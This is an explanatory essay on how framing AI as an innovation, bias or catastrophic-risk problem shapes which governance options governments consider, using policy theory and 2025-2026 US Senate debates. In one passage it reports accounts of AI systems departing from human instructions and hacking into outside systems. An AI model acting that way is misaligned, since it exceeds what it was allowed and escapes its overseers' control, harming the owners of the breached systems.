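# How the framing of AI shapes which governance options governments consider

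## Frames, agendas and what it means to consider an option

Governments have described artificial intelligence (AI) as an engine of growth, a source of discrimination, a possible catastrophe and a threat to social order. Political scientists call such descriptions frames. They study frames because a description of a problem usually implies a remedy, so officials who accept the description work on the remedies that fit it and may never consider others. How much of AI policy this explains is disputed, since lobbying, committee rules and accidents also influence policy regardless of how AI is described.

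In mid-2025, for example, the United States Congress was debating a plan to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Fourteen months later, senators were negotiating a federal power to block the release of unsafe AI models (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, played a central role in both efforts.

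The older idea of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was still under discussion. A House draft of June 2026 contained a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and the senators' own bill would have overridden some state rules too. But the list of policies under discussion had grown, and some of the additions were much more drastic. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that would far outperform people, along with a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).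 By 29 September, the Senate talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### What a frame is

The usual definition comes from the communication scholar Entman (1993), who says in *Framing* that to frame an issue is to select some parts of it and make them more salient (easier to notice and remember), and so to promote one reading of the whole. That reading can define the problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it treated a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheism and aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

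Entman illustrates the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72 per cent. When the researchers instead described the same programmes by how many people would die, with 400 deaths under the certain one, only 22 per cent chose it.

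Participants in that experiment saw both programmes, but people in politics often don't see all the options. Entman's better example of this is the American debate before the 1991 war with Iraq. Political leaders argued over whether to go to war soon or try sanctions first, with war probably later. Almost no prominent figure argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news. The idea won few supporters among the public, leaders felt no pressure to consider it, and the debate stayed within the same frame.

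Policy scholars use "frame" in much the same sense. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues take the idea of policy frames as "diagnostic/prescriptive stories" from Martin Rein and Donald Schön. They also take Carol Bacchi's advice to look for what a proposal leaves out as well as what it contains. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the reader, who comes with beliefs already in place. A count of phrases in ministers' speeches is therefore weak evidence of what ministers thought, and weaker evidence of why they acted.

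### Agendas, options and non-decisions

*Agendas and Agenda Setting*, an open textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives the political scientist John Kingdon's definition of an agenda as, roughly, the list of subjects or problems that officials are paying serious attention to. Kingdon distinguished this list from the list of alternatives, the policies that officials are considering as answers. Many writers use "agenda" to cover both lists, which is fine as long as it is clear which one has changed.

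Separating problems from remedies is useful because a problem can gain attention without determining what should be done about it. In September 2026 several senators agreed that the most capable AI models posed a danger, but the proposed remedies differed. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons-making. The negotiators were discussing a legal duty on developers to design against catastrophic risks. Sanders wanted prohibition. In 2025, by contrast, the problem of conflicting state laws came with a proposed remedy, a moratorium, and much of the bargaining was over how long it should last and which laws to exempt.

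An option is a distinct policy that a government could adopt, such as licensing, audits, liability or a ban. Deciding what counts as distinct takes some judgement. Ten-year and five-year halts on state AI rules are best treated as versions of one option. A power to block a model's release is a different option, even if the same senators support both options.

Some options never reach a decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that researchers studying power in local communities looked for it only in open decisions. These researchers therefore missed nondecision-making, the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A looser definition suits the study of frames better. Under this definition, a non-decision is the exclusion of an option before any formal choice about it, whether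 or not anyone meant to exclude it. For example, officials who sincerely believe that AI policy is about growth can leave licensing off the list of options without manipulating anyone.

The concept has had critics from early on. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam objected that it pointed towards neglected areas but had never become a usable tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions could supply everything it required. The objection has force, because "nothing happened" is hardly a finding until somebody specifies what could have happened and where it would have left a trace.

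### Three frames for AI

Three frames turn up repeatedly in Western arguments about AI. In the innovation frame, AI is a source of growth and national advantage, and the problem is whatever slows it down. In a variant that presents AI as a race, the main danger is falling behind a rival. People who use the innovation frame look to founders, engineers and investors for expertise, and they usually propose public investment, light regulation and one national rulebook in place of many local ones. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium used this frame when they argued that a patchwork of state laws was holding back American firms in competition with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was a top priority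 for Microsoft and Meta and that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it.

In the catastrophic-risk frame, AI is a possible cause of mass harm or loss of human control, with human extinction (existential risk) as the extreme case. The frame focuses on the most capable models, regardless of how they are used. The relevant experts are AI safety researchers and, once governments adopt the frame, specialists in weapons and security such as those at Cantwell's national laboratories. Remedies range from testing before release, to licensing and shutdown powers, to an international halt. Research organisations have long made this case, and by 2026 some members of Congress were making it too. Roll Call reported that one of them, the Democratic representative Ted Lieu, defended the July shutdown bill as a way to prevent "catastrophic harm".

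In the bias frame, AI is a cause of discrimination and rights violations in decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and policing. The people affected by these decisions count as experts, as do the lawyers and social scientists who study systems already in use. Advocates of this frame, mostly civil rights groups and academic critics of the industry, tend to ask for discrimination audits, impact assessments, rights of appeal and bans on particular uses.

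*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) is the fullest side-by-side reading of positions close to these three. It uses one text from each camp. The existential risk text is *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an established organisation in that field. The text for what the paper calls accelerationism is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the text for critical AI scholarship is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The paper compares them on four dimensions: the future each author hopes for or fears, the social order and values each assumes, the role each gives to science and technology, and how much room each leaves for human choice.

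The three camps propose very different remedies. MIRI wants governments to coordinate on a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen trusts markets and the people who build things, and treats regulators as an obstacle. DAIR wants affected communities to be involved from the first formulation of a research question and paid for their work, and it defends the right not to build a harmful system at all. The camps disagree about whose agency to trust, which is harder to compromise on than how strict a rule should be. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that each camp treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. They think this narrows the range of governance options that look viable.

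Oldenburg and Papyshev analyzed only one text per group, which is a small sample, and they call their analysis a snapshot. The choice of genre may also have produced part of the result. People write manifestos to argue that everything depends on acting now, so finding that outlook in three manifesto-style texts is unsurprising. DAIR's document is mainly about how to conduct research and contains few instructions for legislators. The comparison is good evidence that the camps attach different remedies to AI, but not that governments follow them. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it remains unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other channel.

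Official documents also mix frames more than manifestos do. Ulnicane and colleagues read 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 by governments, international bodies, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups in the European Union and the United States. These organisations often blamed the dominance of a few large companies for the neglect of society's needs, and they asked the state both to promote AI and to guard against its risks. Some arguments fit none of the three frames. Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium to defend their states' authority to regulate, and bereaved parents opposed it because of what chatbots and other online products had done to their children.

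### How far an option gets

Saying that a government "considered" an option can mean anything from a paragraph in someone's consultation response to a recorded vote. Sorting options by the stage they reached, on a six-step scale, makes the claim easier to check because each step leaves its own kind of record.

| Stage reached | Records that show it | What those records can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No trace in any of the records below | Private discussion |
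| Raised by outsiders | Consultation responses, open letters, manifestos | Groups without the time or money to write |
| Discussed officially | Hearing transcripts, statements by ministers and legislators | Witnesses whom the chair did not invite |
| Drafted or formally assessed | Bill texts, proposed amendments, impact assessments | Unpublished drafts, and options that officials dropped early |
| Voted on | Recorded votes in committee or the full chamber | Views on one item inside a large package |
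| Enacted | Statute books and official journals | The alternatives that lost |

Impact assessments are especially useful because officials must write down in them which alternatives they regard as realistic. Officials use these documents to compare several policies, often including doing nothing, before they propose a law. Researchers can then compare that list with consultation responses. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Bakiner found that different groups framed their concerns differently and that they disagreed with lawmakers about the ideal form of legal oversight. A researcher can point to a remedy that recurs in such responses but is missing from the official comparison, which partly answers Debnam.

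How far an option has advanced is a poor guide to its chances of becoming law. Sanders's ban was a bill by late September 2026. The proposal to let the federal government block model releases had no public text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it, but the Senate majority leader was involved in the negotiations. The ban was further along the scale, though few people in Washington would have expected it to pass first.

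The absence of an option is the hardest result to interpret, because a frame is only one of the things that can keep an option out. Bachrach and Baratz discuss what the political theorist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like may see every one of them pass, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, a senator may think licensing is the right answer but not introduce a bill because too few colleagues would vote for it. In other cases, the institution may lack the legal authority, an existing law may already do the job, or nobody may have worked out how to make the policy function. An option may also be under discussion in private. Rozen learned the terms of the Senate proposal from aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. An observer with only Congress's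 published documents would have seen much less of it.

The case that a frame excluded an option is stronger if outsiders proposed the option to officials at the time, if another government with similar powers took it up, and if the officials who set it aside called it irrelevant rather than too expensive or unpopular. The case is also stronger if the option returns when the frame changes, though frames seldom change without other things changing too. Rozen connects the pressure on Congress in 2026 with reports of AI systems that had departed from human instructions and hacked into outside systems, and with public warnings from researchers who had left leading companies. Senators may have come to see AI differently and then sought stronger powers, or they may have reacted directly to the break-ins and changed their language afterwards.

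## How defining the problem narrows the list of solutions

The multiple streams model of policymaking, which John Kingdon published in 1984, fits the events in the Senate whether a new view of AI or stronger powers came first. In the model, problems, solutions and political will develop separately, and policy changes when somebody joins them. The model also breaks the route to a new policy into steps, which makes it easier to see where a frame can eliminate an option.

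### Three streams and a window

Kingdon built on the work of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who in 1972 compared organisations to garbage cans into which people throw problems, solutions and choices. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes their list of what these organisations contain, including "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". A solution usually has to exist already when a minister notices a problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that the minister's attention usually moves on before officials can work out the possible answers from scratch and let the minister pick the best.

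In the problem stream, officials can give serious attention to only a few of the many bad conditions they might consider. A disaster or a striking statistic can turn a condition into a problem, but Kingdon thought that even major events fade from attention unless they confirm something "already in the back of people's minds". People use frames to decide what an event is an example of. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which people have seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a legal product that harms those who choose to use it, and as an epidemic. Similarly, an official could read the AI break-ins of 2026 as ordinary security failures, as a loss of human control, or as bad publicity that would slow adoption.

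Meanwhile, researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts develop solutions in the policy stream, often for years and often with another problem in mind. Kingdon called this the "policy primeval soup". Specialists discard ideas that they think would not work (technical feasibility) or that clash with their community's values (value acceptability). Ideas also need a tolerable cost and some chance of acceptance by the public and elected officials. Advocates amend their proposals to meet these tests, a process Kingdon called softening. The same policy can meet the tests more easily in one industry than in another. Zahariadis found that technical feasibility was less of an obstacle to privatising British telecoms than to privatising British rail.

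The framing of a problem affects which policy ideas survive in two ways. It influences who counts as a specialist, so an idea that biosecurity experts consider mature may be unknown to the labour lawyers advising a committee on hiring. It also changes the standard for judging whether an idea would work. An audit for discrimination may work well as a check on hiring but do nothing about pathogens.

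The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. Framing probably matters less here, since an election can produce a majority that wants to act for its own reasons. Even so, politicians need a description of the problem that they can defend in public.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe policy entrepreneurs, who try to use this window by investing time, energy and resources in a change and showing that their preferred solution answers the current problem. Most windows close before anybody succeeds. Even a feasible, popular option can miss its window if nobody connects it to the problem officials are worried about.

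The model is much easier to apply than to test. DeLeo and his co-authors counted 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge the complaint that scholars use the same terms but define them differently. After a law has passed, almost anyone can find three streams behind it. The model works better as a checklist of points where an option might have dropped out, with separate evidence needed for each.

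### Reading a policy backwards

Kingdon studied how a condition gets onto the agenda, while Carol Bacchi, a political scientist at the University of Adelaide, starts from policies already on it. Her method, "What's the Problem Represented to be?", works back from a proposal to the problem it assumes. Bacchi (2012), in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach*, gives the example of training schemes meant to improve women's chances of promotion. Such schemes imply that a lack of training is holding women back. An analyst might then notice that they require nothing of the employers who decide on promotions.

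Analysts using the method ask six questions about a policy: which problem it implies, what assumptions underlie that understanding of the problem, how the understanding came about, what it leaves out, what effects it has, and how people have spread, defended or disputed it. They are supposed to ask the same questions about their own proposals. Bacchi is interested in assumptions that policymakers have never examined, rather than in spin, so the method is useful for finding non-decisions that nobody intended. Bacchi (2016), in *Problematizations in health policy*, objects that Kingdon focuses on explaining how a condition gets onto the agenda, and so plays down how officials understood the problem when it got there.

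Pham and Davies (2024) applied the method to European Union policy in *What problems is the AI act solving?*, an article that Bacchi (2025) recommends as a model in *Governing AI*. They started from the risk tiers in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which put stricter rules on riskier uses, and read back through official documents from 2018 onwards. They found two assumed problems: Europe needs AI to be productive, and some AI threatens the rights of European citizens. The idea of risk allowed the Commission to hold both views at once. They also raised questions the documents left unaddressed, including whether the promised protection covered migrants and other people on the move, and whether the Commission had considered AI's effects outside Europe.

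Pham and Davies acknowledge that they read only policy documents and so ignored industry, the media, national governments and civil society. The omissions they found therefore need the same checks as any other missing option, starting with whether anyone had asked officials to address them.

A comparison of three governments leaves it unclear how much problem definitions explain. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) applied parts of Bacchi's method to policies on automated decisions. They found that the United States worried about an "innovation gap", the European Union about a "trust deficit" and China about a "stability risk", and they argue that these concerns led to distinct kinds of regulation. Yet they found that after 2024 all three governments moved towards softer rules that favoured innovation. Either other pressures, such as competition for investment, outweighed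 the differences, or the three definitions were converging. The documents they studied end in early 2025, well before the Senate began discussing powers to block a model's release.

### One model, two uses

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. An employer uses it to rank job applicants. The same model can also give expert help to someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. The table shows what each frame implies for this hypothetical case.

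| Frame | The problem | Options that follow | Options that are hard to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Employers and laboratories adopt the model too slowly, or face conflicting rules | Research funding, workforce training, voluntary standards, one national rulebook | Licensing before release, compulsory audits of every employer, bans |
| Bias | The model unfairly ranks some groups lower, and applicants cannot find out why | Audits of hiring outcomes, notice to applicants, human review on appeal, liability, a ban on use in hiring | Federal preemption of state discrimination rules, licensing based only on a model's general capability |
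| Catastrophic-risk | The model helps somebody cause mass harm | Tests for dangerous capabilities before release, restricted access, protection against theft, licensing, powers to block release | Appeals for job applicants, audits of individual employers, unrestricted publication of the model |

People can support a policy option even when the frame they use makes it hard to justify. A biosecurity specialist may strongly favour letting job applicants appeal decisions, but a fear of engineered viruses is not a reason to allow such appeals.

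Much of the disagreement is about where to apply the rule. Hiring rules apply to employers when they use the model, but they are useless against the virus because a person planning an attack will not file an impact assessment. Rules on the model apply to the developer before release, but a model that passes every biosecurity test may still rank applicants unfairly. A government could therefore write a good law for half of the case and believe it had finished, because the law addresses the problem as the government defined it.

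Some of the remedies also conflict. Auditors looking for discrimination want access to the model and its training data, while biosecurity specialists want fewer people to have access to anything that would help an attacker. People who use the innovation frame could favor wider or narrower access, since start-ups benefit from models that anyone can download and the companies selling closed models do not.

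People using any of the three frames can justify testing, technical standards, incident reporting and documentation for customers, partly because these terms are so broad. Under the innovation frame, a test checks whether a product is reliable enough to sell. Under the bias frame, it compares how often a model recommends applicants from different groups. Under the catastrophic-risk frame, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. A legislature could pass a "testing" bill with support from all three camps and leave the agency that writes the tests to settle what they should measure.

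Liability is less likely to remain an option under every frame. A court can order a company to compensate a rejected applicant, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so supporters of the catastrophic-risk frame would want measures that apply before the harm occurs. Supporters of the innovation frame might accept liability if a single national standard made the costs predictable.

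### Ethical aims and specific solutions in US documents

Official documents from the late 2010s show a similar pattern, with broad agreement on aims and much less on remedies. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) uses Kingdon's model to study 63 strategic AI documents from 2016 to 2020, mainly from executive agencies, that the US federal government had collected on AI.gov. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs across about 2,300 pages by the events, statistics, frames, problems, solutions and people they mentioned.

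He sorted most of these labels into "traditional" ones, about growth, security and expertise, and "transformative" ones, about social and ethical goals. A "hybrid" group held those that could serve either purpose, such as transparency, standards and risk assessments. He calculated each label's share within a document before combining the results, so that long documents would not dominate.

| Frame in Schiff's study | Documents in which it appears | Documents in which it is the most frequent |
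|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Ethics appears in nearly as many documents as innovation, and 36 documents contain all three frames, but the gap between ethics and innovation is wider when Schiff counts how often each frame comes up. Ethics was common in introductions and mission statements but less common in the detailed parts. Documents also often treated it as a means to another end. The Commerce Department, for instance, worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology".

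The problem the documents named most often was the need to realise AI's benefits. Fairness and bias came up in 41 documents, but the five transformative problems (fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and aligning AI with human values) together made up only about 16 per cent of all mentions of problems. Four familiar solutions (cooperation, research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training) made up 53 per cent of all mentions of solutions. Twenty-four documents proposed engaging the public, usually with few details, whereas plans to involve experts often specified institutions and timelines.

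The result most relevant to the invented case above is that nearly 96 per cent of the events in the documents were traditional ones, such as technical advances and moves by rival countries. Scandals over sexist hiring algorithms and wrongful arrests barely appeared, and neither did Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI. Artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) was mentioned too rarely to be included in Schiff's list of problems. Misuse by hostile actors was on the list, but Schiff classed it as a traditional security concern.

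Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, found a similar mixture in 49 European and American documents. Governments and other bodies presented AI both as a source of growth and as a way to tackle challenges such as disease and climate change. Ulnicane had planned to study the controversy between these two frames but found no open controversy, because the documents used both without addressing whether they were compatible. Unlike Schiff's ethics frame, her societal frame is mostly about problems that AI could solve, so a document can emphasize social goals and still give no reason to regulate AI. Policy discussions tended to present regulation as a threat to competitiveness, with the European Commission as the main exception.

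Schiff offers three preliminary explanations for why so few ethical aims became specific solutions. The first is technical feasibility. Privacy and transparency, which seem to have engineering fixes, received more attention than inequality. The Commerce Department's standards institute reported in 2019 that people agreed AI standards should include ethics, but that it was unclear how to do this or whether the science was ready. Feasibility cannot be the only explanation, because governments have long known how to change taxes and benefits, yet Schiff found proposals for redistributive taxes or a stronger safety net so rare that he dropped them from the analysis.

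Value acceptability better explains why those proposals are missing. Perhaps officials ruled out redistribution because American policymakers would not have tolerated it. But most of the evidence for the values that supposedly excluded the proposals is that the proposals are missing. Early drafts showing that passages on redistribution were deleted, or interviews with the people who wrote them, would make the explanation much stronger.

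The third explanation is that agencies narrow broad aims to fit their own powers and habits. The federal highway safety agency can readily address the safety of self-driving cars but has no obvious way to address inequality. Schiff compared government-wide documents with those for particular sectors and found tentative support for this explanation. Parts of the military and the intelligence services were unusually active on ethics, and the Air Force even warned that AI "is not the solution to every problem". The military's activity is consistent with the explanation, because the armed forces decide how to use their own weapons and can therefore turn a principle into an order. Agency constraints seem to limit which me-too principles agencies can act on. These constraints have little to do with framing, because a highway official who fully accepted the bias frame would still have no authority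 over hiring.

Schiff acknowledges the study's limits. He did all the coding himself, so it is unknown how much a second reader would have agreed. The documents stop in 2020 and leave out most of what happens in hearings, private meetings and lobbying. They also combine the end of the Obama administration with nearly all of Donald Trump's first term, which could hide a change between the two. Paragraph counts measure attention, but one binding sentence may matter more than ten pages of enthusiasm. The study is good evidence of which options officials discussed in public, but weak evidence of which ones they drafted or rejected in private.

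### When the solution comes first

If solutions already exist when a problem arises, they may narrow how the problem is defined, and the frame may do little more than present them. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon wrote that people develop solutions out of self-interest, for example to keep their jobs or expand their units, and not in response to a problem. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

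Federal preemption of state AI laws fits the objection well, since the proposal survived the shift from arguments about China to arguments about dangerous models. Companies that dislike complying with many different state laws have a reason to support preemption whichever problem is getting the most attention, and their interests explain its persistence better than any frame does.

However, the terms changed from a simple halt on state rules to a package that could also impose federal safety duties on developers. Presenting AI as dangerous makes it awkward to remove state protections without offering something in return. Supporters may have learned this from the moratorium's defeat without any change in framing, so this case can't show whether framing caused the new terms.

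Kingdon wrote that the content of ideas was integral to decision-making, "far from being mere smokescreens or rationalizations". In an essay on AI law, Boine goes further and treats the choice of a narrative as a form of governance in itself. That claim seems too strong for an option like preemption, whose wealthy sponsors can look for a new justification when the old one fails. It is more plausible for an option like appeals for job applicants, which has fewer powerful sponsors and depends more on officials seeing unfair hiring as the problem.

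Comparing successive drafts of a proposal can help show whether a new frame changed its content or only how advocates presented it. If the proposal existed before the frame and its text stays the same when advocates change their justification, the frame probably affected only the presentation. If the duties, exemptions or responsible agency also change, the new definition of the problem may have contributed. A simultaneous change in bargaining power could also explain those changes, and only a study that varies the frame alone, as some experiments on legislators do, can rule that out.

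## Why policy attention stays stable and then changes suddenly

Kingdon's model explains how a window opens better than it explains why most policies go years without one. Brookings describes a known difficulty in explaining why policy areas often stay the same while many of the things that should cause them to change keep changing. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a theory, punctuated equilibrium, to explain both the long quiet periods and the sudden changes. Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (2018), trace the name to the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in 1972 that species change little for long periods and then change quickly. In politics, a punctuation is a large, sudden change in attention or policy after a period of stability.

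### Limited attention and policy monopolies

Like Kingdon's model, the theory begins with a shortage of attention. Political leaders work on one or a few issues at a time and leave most issues to groups of specialists, who handle thousands at once, mostly out of public view. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) calls the leaders' work serial processing and the specialists' work parallel processing. Specialists bargain over small adjustments, and big changes tend to come after an issue has moved up to the leaders.

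When a single interest dominates one of these groups, it has a policy monopoly, which means that its authority over the issue is accepted and people rarely challenge the shared understanding of it. Baumgartner and his co-authors call that understanding the policy image, a mixture of facts and emotive appeals. It resembles a frame, but an institution is already acting on it. This makes it harder for outsiders to get a rival option considered, because they have to persuade people whose work depends on the current policy, and no other official has the authority to take the idea up.

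Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) describes how members protect such an arrangement. They may argue that earlier decisions solved the main problem and only details remain, or present the issue as too technical for outsiders. Members who lose an argument usually don't take it elsewhere, because involving more people would reduce their influence. The theory's term for this damping of pressure is negative feedback, which works like a thermostat offsetting changes in a room's temperature.

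### Nuclear power in the United States

The best-known example is civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created "a virtual government monopoly of the technology", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, and a 1954 law opened nuclear technology to wider use. One agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to both encourage nuclear power and ensure its safety, which another official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a "statutory conflict of interest". In Congress, a joint committee of both chambers had "exclusive jurisdiction" over the subject, according to Power magazine.

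Atomic power had a very favourable image. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for the book that launched the theory, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Supporters also promised jobs, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. Once the government had committed itself, the press and the public lost interest and left the details to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the industry and a few congressional committees. *Somebody Fouled Up*, an article in The New Republic, later described a "self-serving network of cooperation" among the AEC, manufacturers, banks, utilities and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The phrase was a critic's, but the article drew on a 400-page report that consultants had written for the AEC and the Justice Department in 1968.

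In the late 1960s, environmentalists, local residents and some nuclear scientists began to challenge nuclear power's positive image. They raised safety concerns at public hearings on licences for new plants. Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, became a leader of the movement. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts his testimony at the commission's 1972 hearings on reactor safety. During the 1970s, negative articles about nuclear power began to outnumber positive ones. The critics needed to shift people's attention to accidents, but they did not have to refute the old claims about cheap power and jobs.

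They also took the issue to new venues, meaning institutions with authority over it, such as a committee, ministry, court or state legislature. Searching for a more sympathetic venue is called venue shopping. A 1969 environmental law gave campaigners better access to the courts, and judges applied it to licences the AEC had already granted. State and local governments used planning laws to delay construction. More congressional committees took up the subject, and their attention became increasingly negative. Each new venue gave the safety image some legitimacy and gave officials elsewhere a reason to get involved, a process called positive feedback.

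Moving an issue to another institution can also backfire. Baumgartner and colleagues note that when immigrant rights groups in Europe won cases in national courts, their opponents appealed to the European Union and weakened those victories.

Positive feedback makes causes hard to separate. Baumgartner and colleagues cite American crime policy in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They say it is impossible to tell which of the three increases in attention was the primary cause. A researcher who measured only press coverage could easily attribute the whole policy change to a new frame.

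The last step is a change in institutions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the main safety regulator until 1975 (Walker, 1997), when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over that work but not the AEC's job of promoting the industry. The new commission still exists, although public interest in reactors has risen and fallen several times since. People who want to loosen the rules now have to deal with an organisation that earlier critics helped create.

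The nuclear industry had commissioned no new plants since 1977, by Cairney's account, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island reinforced a decline that was already under way. Many people nonetheless remember the accident as the turning point. Similarly, Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, put the break in press coverage of pesticides at 1957, five years before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), the book usually associated with the change. On average, 93 per cent of articles were favourable before 1957 and 29 per cent after it.

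Nuclear power also had commercial problems, including high construction costs, and the history of one industry can't settle how much its image contributed. Another weakness is that Baumgartner and Jones chose their cases, eight of them in the 1991 proposal, and researchers are more likely to notice issues with dramatic histories.

### How to measure sudden change

Researchers test whether policy in general behaves this way by looking for a pattern in large collections of data. Suppose pressure on a government grows by one unit a year. A government that responded in proportion would change its policy by 1 every year. A government that acted only when the accumulated pressure reached ten would make nine yearly changes of 0 and then one of 10. After ten years, the two policies would be in the same place.

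If policy responds smoothly to many small, independent pressures, its yearly changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If policy responds only when pressure passes a threshold, the distribution will be leptokurtic, meaning that most changes will be close to zero, a few will be very large, and fewer will be moderate than a bell curve predicts.

Kurtosis puts a number on it. It is the fourth central moment (the average of the distances from the mean, each raised to the fourth power) divided by the square of the variance (the average of the squared distances). A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. For the government with the threshold, the calculation goes as follows:

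- The mean change is 1, so nine changes lie 1 away from it and one lies 9 away.
- The variance is (9 × 1 + 81) / 10 = 9.
- The fourth central moment is (9 × 1 + 6,561) / 10 = 657.
- The kurtosis is 657 / 81, or about 8.1.

The single jump accounts for 6,561 of the 6,570 in the third step. A typing error in one year's budget would have just as much influence. *When Heavy Tails Disrupt Statistical Inference* (2025) explains a deeper problem. In some distributions with many extreme values, the variance and higher moments are infinite, so there is no true kurtosis to estimate.

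Researchers therefore usually prefer L-kurtosis, which doesn't raise anything to a power. It is a ratio. The numerator comes from drawing four changes at random and sorting them from smallest to largest. It is the gap between the outer two minus three times the gap between the middle two, averaged over all possible draws and divided by four. The denominator measures ordinary spread and is half the average gap between two changes drawn at random. L-kurtosis is high when most changes are close together and a few are far away. It is about 0.123 for a normal distribution and cannot exceed 1. Both the numerator and the denominator are finite if the mean exists. Workman and Thomas (2024) call L-kurtosis the traditional approach in studies of public budgets but report a recent debate over whether it is the best one.

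### What budgets and agendas show

Epp and Baumgartner calculated an L-kurtosis of 0.621 for 3,831 yearly changes in US federal spending across 66 categories from 1947 to 2012, about five times the value for a normal distribution. Cairney notes that in an earlier version of the data, with roughly 3,300 changes, a normal distribution would have produced 15 to 20 outliers, but 75 changes were increases of more than 160 per cent. *The More Things Change, the More Things Stay the Same* (Breunig, 2006) found mostly small changes and occasional extreme ones in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom as well as the United States, so the pattern doesn't depend on the American separation of powers.

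How suddenly policy changes depends on how hard it is to act. Beyer and colleagues describe a comparison of 15 American datasets, ranging from inputs such as election results, through congressional hearings, to laws and budgets. All of them showed long stable periods interrupted by sudden, large changes, and the changes became more extreme as collective action became harder. Researchers found the same tendency in Belgium and Denmark, where the stage of the policy process mattered more than the country. Much of this work uses data from the Comparative Agendas Project, in which scholars from nearly 20 countries have sorted more than two million political events into the same set of topics. For AI, this implies that legislatures are likely to take up new options in hearings fairly readily but enact them rarely, in bursts.

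A large change in a budget does not necessarily mean a change in policy. Epp and Baumgartner compared three kinds of spending by how closely each year's figure matched the previous year's.

| Spending category | Correlation with the previous year | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | 0.99 | Steady growth with almost no large shifts |
| Space flight | 0.95 | A huge rise for the Moon landings, and later spending that never fell back to its old level |
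| Disaster relief and insurance | 0.20 | Sudden rises and falls as disasters come and go |

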